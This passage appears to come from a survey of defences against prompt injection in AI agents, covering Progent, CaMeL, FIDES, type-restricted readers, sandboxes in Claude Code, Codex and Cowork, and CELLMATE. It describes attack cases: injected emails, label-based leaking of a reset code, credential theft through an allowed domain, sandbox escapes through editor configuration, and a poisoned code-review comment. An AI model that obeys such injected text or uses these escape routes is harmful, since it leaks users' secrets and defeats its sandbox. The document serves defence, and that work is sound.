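Approving every update was safer than allowing none, probably because most updates narrow the policy, for example by replacing "any recipient" with a particular name. Applying the updates that narrow the policy and rejecting those that expand it was safer still, but this can block tasks like Alice's list.

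On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. The model that wrote the policy had allowed them because they seemed relevant to the task. When Shi and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, knowing which tools to trust, no attack succeeded.

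These results support the view that models can write useful policies, despite Li and Zhao's doubts. A model can exclude most of what an attacker wants without describing the user's authority perfectly. But attack success on AgentDojo depended on the model, ranging from 1% to just under 5% across those that Shi and colleagues tried as policy writers. These tests also used static attacks, though success rose only marginally in a smaller test with attacks aimed at the policy updates.

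Li and Zhao suggest that developers who check actions outside the model could do without defences inside it, but Progent's results give a reason to keep both. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 4.8% of the time without Progent and 0.3% with it. Defences inside the model also help in cases a policy cannot cover, such as the false sentence in Anna's summary.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agent's utility on both benchmarks, while Betser and colleagues describe a clear loss of utility. Betser and colleagues found Progent's documentation insufficient, so they took its results from another paper instead of running it themselves. The two accounts may concern different versions and test conditions. A developer considering Progent should therefore measure how many of their own users' tasks it blocks.

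### When users approve without reading

Both the Rule of Two and Progent fall back on human approval when an agent needs more power than the rules allow. This works only if people read what they approve. Someone who has confirmed dozens of harmless requests may confirm the next one out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Asking users for approval less often should help, and Progent's solver makes this possible. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. But at that rate, an assistant that performed 40 tasks a day, with five policy updates in each, would make 200 updates and 12 requests for approval a day, or more than 4,000 requests a year. If an attacker caused one of them, the user would have to notice it among thousands of legitimate ones.

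Shi and colleagues did not study how real people respond to these requests. For the setting with human review, they assumed a user who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any malicious address. The 0% in the table therefore shows what an attentive and well-informed reviewer could achieve. Automatic approval represents a user who accepts everything. The 1.0% for that setting is somewhat reassuring about careless users, but most of the attacks behind it did not try to obtain extra permissions.

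Even an attentive user may not know whether to approve a request. When the assistant asks for permission to email `support@account-check.example` during a password reset, the user has to know whether that address belongs to the website. The request may also include an explanation written by the attacker. It would be safer to show the exact call, including the recipient and the text, in a display that ordinary code generates from the call's arguments.

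Progent can approve expansions automatically for chosen tools, such as those that only read trusted local data, and still require confirmation for the rest. This reduces interruptions, but whoever chooses the tools has to judge each one correctly. The injection that beat AgenTRIM showed that even a read-only tool can be useful to an attacker.

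## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Progent checks tool calls after the agent's model has read the attacker's text. A developer can also keep that text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. One model plans and acts without seeing any emails or web pages, and a second model with no access to tools reads them.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with three parts:

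- The planner, which he calls the privileged LLM, is a model that receives the user's request and can call tools.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.
- The controller is ordinary code that runs the tool calls and stores their results.

When a tool or the quarantined model returns text, the controller saves it under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass the name to another tool or have the controller display the contents, but it never reads them.

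Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise new mail, and the inbox contains the password-reset code and the attacker's message:

1. The planner requests the new mail. The controller fetches both messages and stores them as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`, and the controller replaces the name with the messages.
3. The quarantined model follows the attacker's instruction to forward the code. It has no tool for this, so it can only write text, which the controller stores as `$VAR2`.
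4. The planner knows only that a summary exists. It tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The user sees a strange summary, but the assistant sends nothing. The planner has a tool for sending mail, but the attacker's words never reach the planner. This defence assumes that the controller has no faults and that the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes text from a malicious page into the request, the injection goes straight to the planner.

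The summary shown to the user can still do harm. The quarantined model read both messages, so if it was hijacked, it could put an image address containing the code in the summary. Willison therefore wants assistants to show only links and images from approved addresses. Even then, the summary could persuade the user to paste a scrambled copy of their data into the attacker's website. He called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats it.

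### An address the planner cannot check

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another weakness in Willison's design, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner passes this address on without reading it, and the attacker receives the document.

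The attacker has changed the data that passes through the tools, but not which tools run or in what order (the control flow). Willison's design protects only the control flow.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and a different group of co-authors addressed this weakness in 2025 with CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs. If the user wants to remind Bob of a meeting and his address is in the latest email, the program might be:

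```
mail = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, body="We meet tomorrow at ten")
```

An interpreter, which accepts only a restricted form of Python, runs the program. It attaches a record to every value, called a capability, which states where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their origins:

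| Value | Origin | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Whoever wrote the email | No |
| `address` | Extracted from `mail` | No |
| The body of the reminder | Written by the planner from the user's request | Yes |

Before each tool call, a policy checks these records. For example, it might allow `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted. Since the address comes from an email, the interpreter cannot simply send the reminder. The policy can accept an address that the user has already approved, and the assistant can ask the user about any other address.

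The record of permitted readers allows a check that Progent's rules on arguments cannot perform. If only the user may read the reset code, a policy can block any message to someone else that includes text derived from the email containing the code, even if the quarantined model has reworded or encoded the code.

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" and gives strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put its utility on AgentDojo at 67%, but give no figure for the same agent without the defence. Their figure is second-hand, and they cite an unrelated paper on poisoned training data as its source. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky.

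Tallam and Miller also estimate that using two models doubles the number of model calls. At GPT-4's response times, an assistant checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and using ordinary code to extract data from standard formats. They say these measures cut token use and delay by up to half in their internal tests.

Someone also has to write and update the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving actions, and it says the system does not fully solve prompt injection.

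Some leaks escape CaMeL's records because the secret affects what the program does, not what it sends. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies. No request contains the number, but whoever runs the website can count the requests. How long a program takes, or whether it stops with an error, can also reveal secrets. The planner writes the program without reading the email, so an email cannot insert such a loop, but the user's request might lead to one.

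### Labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that also tracks where data comes from. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Each value has a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the value. If the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

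readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the user and the website may read the email with the reset code, while the user and the attacker may read the attacker's message. Only the user may read both messages, so only the user may read text that draws on both. If the assistant tries to send that text to the attacker, the attempt fails the check.

The conversation that the planner reads also has a label. In a simple agent, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and every later tool call inherits that label. FIDES prevents this by hiding a value in a variable whenever showing it would worsen the conversation's label. The planner might see an email's sender and date but not its subject or body. It can have a quarantined model process the hidden text, or open the variable and accept the worse label.

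FIDES can enforce two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments depend on trusted data.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

Both policies are too strict for some ordinary requests. If the user asks the assistant to summarise today's mail and send the summary to Anna, the summary contains untrusted text and draws on messages that Anna did not receive. A developer can relax the policies by requiring only that the choice of tool and the recipient be trusted. The assistant can then send the summary, because the user named Anna. The attacker still cannot choose the recipient, but he can put a false sentence about bank details in the summary, as he could under Progent.

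### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee about confidential data is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the user's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the agent's steps. Explicit secrecy requires that the public parts of g(d₁) and g(d₂) be identical. The agent therefore cannot copy a secret, or anything computed from it, anywhere the attacker can see.

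The definition keeps the steps fixed, so it does not cover what an attacker can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose the agent sends one standard message if the reset code is even and another if it is odd. Neither message contains the code, but the recipient learns one bit of it. Costa and colleagues chose not to require a stronger guarantee because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read private data.

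The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives utility without attacks in each of the four environments, and the number of successful attacks, excluding cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Simple agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
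| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack even without hidden variables, but they also blocked much of the simple agent's legitimate work. Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete more tasks under the same checks, and Costa and colleagues report an average gain of 8 points over the simple agent. Average utility across the four environments still fell from 84% without checks to 50% with them.

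Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. FIDES with checks completed 41% of the travel tasks using GPT-4o and 68% using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now old.

The security result also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data has no such list and may trust a field that an attacker can write to. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password because it saw a large amount. The labels treated the amount as trusted, although anyone who sends money to the user can choose it.

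### Passing back only numbers and labels

Hiding text in variables does not help if the planner needs to know something about the text to choose the next step. Willison's original design makes one exception for this case by letting the controller show the planner a label from a fixed list.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend this exception. Their quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, choices from a fixed list and short lists of these. Any free text stays in a variable that the planner cannot read. They built three agents, each with and without this restriction:

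| Agent | What the planner learns | Utility, without / with the defence | Attack success, without / with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Arranging meetings (GPT-4o) | The time slots that the other person suggests | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

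The restriction didn't hurt performance when a few numbers captured what the planner needed. A bug report is harder to reduce to a few numbers because its wording often explains what is wrong. The bug-fixing agent also needed a judge that had read the report. A model that saw only the permitted values wrote three repair plans, and the judge returned the number of the best one. Jacob and colleagues say that deciding which values to pass back took considerable testing.

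They tested each agent with a single fixed injection, but the main argument for the defence is its design. An attacker cannot write an instruction in a field that accepts only a time slot. Number fields need an upper limit, because a long enough number can encode a sentence. The shopping agent's scores run from 0 to 10, which is too small a range for this.

A hijacked quarantined model can still return false values, such as one that sends the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection. Their shopping agent is partly protected because it uses the median of the review scores. With ten reviews, one false score can barely move the median, and an attacker would need to control about half of the reviews to set it freely.

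### How much a label can leak

A label can also carry private information out, if the attacker can see what the agent does with it. One choice from k labels carries at most log₂ k bits, so n choices carry at most

n × log₂ k bits.

A choice among four labels carries at most 2 bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it contains log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. Ten choices have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outcomes, just enough to identify any code.

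Suppose the mail assistant labels each message as an invoice, a meeting request, a complaint or something else, and sends a different standard reply for each. The attacker sends ten messages, each with an instruction to choose the label according to a different part of the six-digit reset code. If the quarantined model has the code in its input and obeys every time, the attacker can work out the code from the ten replies. A simpler scheme that encodes one digit at a time needs two messages per digit, or 12 in all.

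As with the single-task summariser, reading each message separately prevents this leak. If the model must read several messages together, the developer can limit how many automatic replies each sender gets. Using fewer labels only slows the attack. With two labels, the attacker would need at least 20 messages instead of ten.

A single wrong label can also do harm without leaking anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model reading it answer yes, and the assistant then sends the file to the accountants, as its rules permit. The attacker could have achieved the same by sending a fake invoice, so the injection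 gains them little here, but they would gain more if the label triggered a payment.

### A single-task model as the reader

The quarantined model only turns text into an answer and doesn't choose tools, so a single-task model suits the role. Willison relays the CaMeL paper's point that extracting data is probably easier than planning, so a smaller model could do it. That model could run on the user's own device, and then the planner's provider would never receive the user's mail.

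Training the reader with a method like Jatmo's would also make it less likely to be hijacked. This matters most when the reader's answer goes directly into a tool call, as Bob's address did.

Each narrow reading model does only one job, so the planner would have to choose from a set of trained readers, and unusual questions would still need a general model. FIDES used GPT-4o for both planning and reading, so its results do not show how much a reader that resists prompt injection would help.

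### Which tasks fit the separation

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They describe six designs that each give up some tasks in return for security. All six are meant to stop untrusted text from triggering a consequential action.

| Design | How it works | What injected data can still do |
|---|---|---|
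| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model does not read the data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Cause its own document to be misjudged |
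| Dual LLM | The planner passes on variables that it cannot read | Change what the variables contain |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, because this design targets injections in the prompt |

A fixed plan can still be unsafe. An assistant that organises files might commit to using only a search command and a command that moves files, but an injection could still make it search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer a design in which a separate model examines each file and can return only a category.

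They expect a mail and calendar assistant to get few requests where the sequence of actions should depend on untrusted text. For example, if the user wants to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the planner can write a plan to find the most frequent contacts and send each of them the notice, without having their names in advance.

Requests to answer an email are harder to secure. Even if the plan is fixed, the sender's message influences what the assistant looks up and writes. An injection could make the assistant hide private data in the reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user could miss when checking the draft.

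The separation is poorly suited to tasks in which the agent must read something before it can know what to do next. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the sequence of actions depends on the data the agent reads. It did in only 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is right to block these under its policies, because it cannot distinguish a genuine instruction in the file from an attacker's.

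The planner can still do some of these tasks if the quarantined model gives it only a restricted answer. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model, which can answer only yes or no, whether any of the emails does. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An attacker can still create an unwanted event and write its description, but cannot make the assistant do anything else.

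This works because the planner knows in advance what it might have to do. If the user asks the assistant to complete everything on a to-do list, the planner can offer the quarantined model a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. Tasks that need any other action remain undone. Similarly, if an agent that answers questions from a database cannot see the results of a query, it cannot judge whether they answer the question or whether to try another query.

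### From research code to agents that operate a computer

Google has published code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has published code for FIDES. In July 2025, Tallam and Miller described CaMeL as a prototype that needed more work before companies could rely on it. They proposed checking read-only actions lightly and reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026) still called CaMeL promising, and combined it with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

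Agents that operate a computer are a difficult case because they normally look at the screen before every click, and a planner that is not allowed to see untrusted text cannot see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to solve this by having the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another call checks the description against a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the yes or no branch.

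These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan is fallbacks that the agent does not use on a given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently solve without the defence. The protected version solved 62 of them with five attempts at each, but only 31 with one attempt.

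They also report that the design raised the share of tasks completed by UI-TARS, a small open model, from 24.4% to 29.0%, a relative improvement of 19%. The higher figure allows three attempts per task; with one attempt, it is 22.0%. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded.

The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

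Neither version includes the data policies that protected Bob's document. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website. An attacker can therefore steer the agent into a different branch of its own program by deceiving the vision model about what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The program included a step for handling such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not for another. In a second attack, they altered an advertisement's pixels to mislead the vision model. This attack got past a check by another model, even though they had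 made that model so cautious that it often rejected harmless screens.

The attacker is still limited to steps that the planner wrote, so he cannot add one that emails the user's password. The attack also becomes harder as the plan becomes more specific. Almost every browsing program has a step for cookie banners, which an attacker can exploit with one false reading. To misdirect a bank transfer, he would have to predict the details of the plan and produce several consistent false readings.

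## Sandboxes around the agent

Progent's rules work because a tool such as `send_email` does one thing, and its arguments show what that is. This isn't true of the shell that coding agents use. It runs any command the model writes, and one command can start any other program on the computer.

Suppose a policy lets a coding agent run only the command that starts a project's tests. The tests execute the project's own code, which can read the user's files, connect to a server or start more programs. None of this appears in the tool call that the policy checked. NVIDIA's AI Red Team gives this as the reason for operating-system controls in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, and adds that attackers often use an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

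A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox makes the kernel block requests that break the sandbox's rules. The same rules apply to every program that the first one starts. As with Progent's rules, the wording of an injection cannot change what these rules block.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test that shows why sandboxes are useful. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a malicious prompt. The prompt included ordinary setup steps, but it also told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so training to distrust web pages and emails gave the model no reason to refuse. Limiting outgoing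 traffic would have stopped the upload, and limiting which files the agent could read would have protected the credentials.

### What each part blocks

NVIDIA divides its controls into required and recommended ones. The workspace is the folder with the project that the agent is working on.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Harm it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections only to approved addresses | Required | Sending data to the attacker, or giving him remote control of the computer |
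| No writing outside the workspace | Required | Planting programs or startup files that later run with the user's full permissions |
| No writing to configuration files, even inside the workspace | Required | Loosening the agent's own rules, or planting commands that run outside the sandbox |
| No reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Finding keys and exploring the computer |
| Code editor and its helper programs inside the sandbox too | Recommended | Escaping through files that those programs run |
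| A separate kernel | Recommended | Exploiting a flaw in the computer's own kernel |
| Secrets kept from the agent | Recommended | Stealing passwords and access tokens |
| Regular clean-up | Recommended | Collecting code and secrets left over from earlier tasks |

The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, while one that can change any file could alter the system to give itself network access. This may also be why NVIDIA recommends limits on reading files but does not require them, since an attacker cannot use a stolen key if the agent cannot send it anywhere. But without those limits, only the network rule protects the key, and a single mistake in that rule could expose it.

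Kernel separation guards against flaws in the operating system. An ordinary container gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the computer's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. NVIDIA suggests small virtual machines, which start faster than full ones, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also advises developers to run agent-written code in virtual machines. The gVisor container system is a compromise that handles most kernel requests in a substitute kernel. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs on claude.ai, where each session gets a temporary set of files.

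The most reliable way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a program outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token. The agent sends its code changes to this program with a credential that works nowhere else. The program checks that the changes are going to the agreed branch, adds the real token and forwards the changes to GitHub. A hijacked agent can still submit bad code to that branch, but it cannot steal the token.

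The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes the user's secrets available only during a setup phase, before the agent starts. This phase has network access and installs the software that the project needs. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, the network access. This protects the secrets from injections that the agent reads, though a malicious package could still steal them during setup.

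### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

On a user's own computer, both agents rely on sandboxing features that already exist. On macOS they use Apple's Seatbelt, and on Linux they use bubblewrap, an open-source tool. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox works only inside a Linux subsystem. The defaults in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* differ:

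| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | Only after the user switches it on | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | The user approves each new domain | Off |
| Files that commands cannot change | Claude Code's own settings | Folders with Git data and agent configuration |
| What if a task needs more? | The agent can ask to run the command outside the sandbox | The agent can ask for approval |

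Claude Code's default sandbox settings leave several gaps. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including the usual folders for cloud credentials and private keys. They also inherit any passwords stored in environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to the next. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Users and administrators can close all of these gaps, but someone who turns on the sandbox without changing the defaults may wrongly believe that commands cannot read their keys.

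Both companies are also more lenient about approvals than NVIDIA, which wants the user to confirm every exception. Once a user approves a domain in Claude Code, the agent can use it again without asking. OpenAI's own staff can approve a type of action in Codex for a whole session (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also lets Codex run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub.

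These choices reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic first reported the 84% figure from internal use, without explaining how it was measured. A reduction that large would be much more convenient for developers, but it wouldn't show that they read the remaining requests more carefully.

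OpenAI's documentation gives no comparable figure for Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent do anything without asking. A sandbox gives them a third option, which may be its main benefit for people who would otherwise have chosen full access.

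Both companies also let a model handle some approvals. In Claude Code, the model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using the model as an additional layer inside a sandbox.

Anthropic uses a stricter design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because its users may not be able to tell whether a shell command is safe. Code runs in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. Login credentials are kept outside the virtual machine.

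This isolation causes practical problems. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. A hijacked agent can use whatever access such a tool provides, so the virtual machine protects the user only from code that runs inside it. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor what happened in the virtual machine, so they can only retrieve logs afterwards.

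### Data that leaves through an allowed address

Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com`. An outside researcher showed that this was enough to steal files. A document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted addresses.

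Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the address. A program inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and forwards only those with the session's own token. Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to the list of allowed domains lets the agent do anything that anyone can do on that domain. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff allows every address under `openai.com`, so it may need a similar check.

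Many allowed domains offer even more ways out of the sandbox. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so allowing `github.com` gives an agent access to pages that an attacker controls. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code's sandbox checks only the name of the site a program asks for and does not decrypt the connection, so a program may be able to use an allowed name to reach a different site. A company can replace this check with one that decrypts and inspects traffic, but it must set up and maintain that system itself.

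### Files that a program outside the sandbox runs

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still cause a command to run outside it. Many programs on developers' computers read project files automatically. For example, a code editor may run a project's build instructions when the user opens the folder. If a hijacked agent wrote those instructions, the editor runs them with the user's full permissions.

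In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (July 2026) reported seven findings of this and related kinds from tests of the code editor Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for such agents.

| Product | How a command got past the limits | Response listed by Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent changed a project's copy of Python, which an editor extension then ran | Fixed |
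| Cursor | The agent stored Git settings under an unexpected folder name, and the editor's Git extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent wrote a configuration file with a command that the editor ran | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | An approved command could have side effects that its name did not suggest | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker, a program with wide access to the computer | Fixed |
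| Antigravity | The agent wrote a task that the editor later ran | Google lowered the severity rating |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete | Google lowered the severity rating |

Google judged both Antigravity findings difficult to exploit, because the user would first have to trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. That is a weak reason for leaving a vulnerability unfixed, since developers often download strangers' projects.

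Published accounts disagree about whether the Docker finding was fixed. Cohen and colleagues list it as fixed, but Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, reports that only Cursor fixed it, while OpenAI classed the report as informational and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* counts three vendors that released fixes, one more than Miner's account supports. Developers who use Docker should check whether their agent can still reach it. Anthropic gives the same warning about Claude Code, because access to Docker can amount to access to the whole computer.

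The findings also show that NVIDIA's requirement to protect configuration files is hard to meet, because someone first has to know which files count as configuration. In one of the Cursor cases, the editor accepted a settings file in Claude Code's format, so a list of Cursor's own files would have missed it. In four of the seven cases, part of the editor ran something the agent had written. Putting the editor in the same sandbox as the agent should have contained all four, even without a complete list of dangerous files. NVIDIA only recommends this, but Pillar's results are a good argument for requiring it.

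### Settings that take effect too early

A project can contain settings for the agent itself, which gives an attacker a way to act before the sandbox or the user's approval applies. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could include a command to run automatically. An attacker could therefore publish a project that ran their command as soon as a developer opened it in Claude Code, without having to fool the model.

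Anthropic received three reports of this type between mid-2025 and January 2026. It changed Claude Code to ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. This protects users who refuse, but those who want help with an unfamiliar project will probably accept.

According to Anthropic, the failures in its products came from components it had written itself, such as the program that checked addresses for Cowork. The standard parts, including gVisor and the virtual machine software, have been attacked by security researchers for much longer, and they did not fail.

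### A poisoned repository

UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* compare defences using an example in which a developer asks a coding agent to review a stranger's proposed change to a project and run its tests. A comment in the change tells AI reviewers that they must first upload the developer's private key to a diagnostics site. Now suppose that the project folder also contains an access token for a test service, and that the sandbox lets the agent read and write only in that folder.

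With the network off, the attack goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the change, and the model follows the comment.
2. The agent runs a command to read the private key. The key is outside the project folder, so the kernel refuses.
3. The model tries the access token instead. The agent can read it, because it is in the folder.
4. The agent tries to upload the token, but has no network connection.
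5. The agent runs the tests and writes its review.

The attacker has received nothing. Under Claude Code's default settings, the second step would have succeeded and the agent would also have had the private key. Only the network limit would then have protected the key.

The agent can still prepare a later attack. It could copy the token into one of the project's files, and if the developer publishes the project without noticing, the token becomes public. It could also change the program's source code. When the developer runs the program outside the sandbox, the new code has access to the private key and the network. Protecting configuration files does not prevent this, since a coding agent must be able to edit source code.

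The developer can catch both by reading the agent's changes, and can easily undo them with version control. But as noted in the slides, restoring a file does not make a leaked key secret again.

Now suppose that the tests need to download software packages, so the developer allows one host. The attacker's own server is still out of reach. What happens to the token depends on what the allowed host accepts:

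| Allowed host | Can the attacker get the token? |
|---|---|
| A public site where anyone can upload files | Yes, if the comment includes a key to an account he controls there |
| The same site, with a check on which account the agent uses | Not through his own account |
| A company server that only provides approved packages | No, unless he can read that server's logs |

The developer could also remove the token before starting the agent, which would make the choice of host much less important. If the tests need a token, a temporary one with few permissions would limit the loss.

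### What stays possible inside the sandbox

A sandbox cannot protect what the user puts inside it. An agent with write access to a folder can ruin every file in it, and an agent with a password for a company database can do whatever that password allows. The mail assistant from the earlier sections gains little from a sandbox because it has access to the user's mailbox. If it can send email, it can send the password-reset code without touching a file or breaking a network rule. A policy on recipients, or a planner that never reads the attacker's message, protects it better.

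A sandbox also doesn't prevent false or harmful output. A hijacked reviewer can approve a change that contains a security hole, and a hijacked research agent can recommend the attacker's product. NVIDIA's guidance excludes such output and makes it the user's responsibility. This exclusion is significant for a coding agent, because its main output is code that someone will run.

### Turning clicks into actions that a rule can judge

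Browser agents need a different kind of boundary. They click and type on websites, usually in a browser where the user is already logged in to several accounts. They cannot work without network access, and, as with other agents that operate a computer, the coordinates of a click are not enough for a rule to determine whether to allow it.

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried blocking an agent from going directly to a particular website, but the agent used a search engine and clicked on the result. They therefore moved the check to the requests the browser sends to websites. Placing an order on Amazon, for example, ends in the same kind of request whichever way the agent reaches the checkout.

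CELLMATE, a browser extension, needs each website, or someone acting for it, to supply an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order", and a set of ready-made policies, such as allowing orders up to a chosen amount. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the policies the task needs and fills in the amounts before the agent reads any web page. The user confirms the result. The extension then blocks any listed action that these policies don't allow and all access to unrelated websites.

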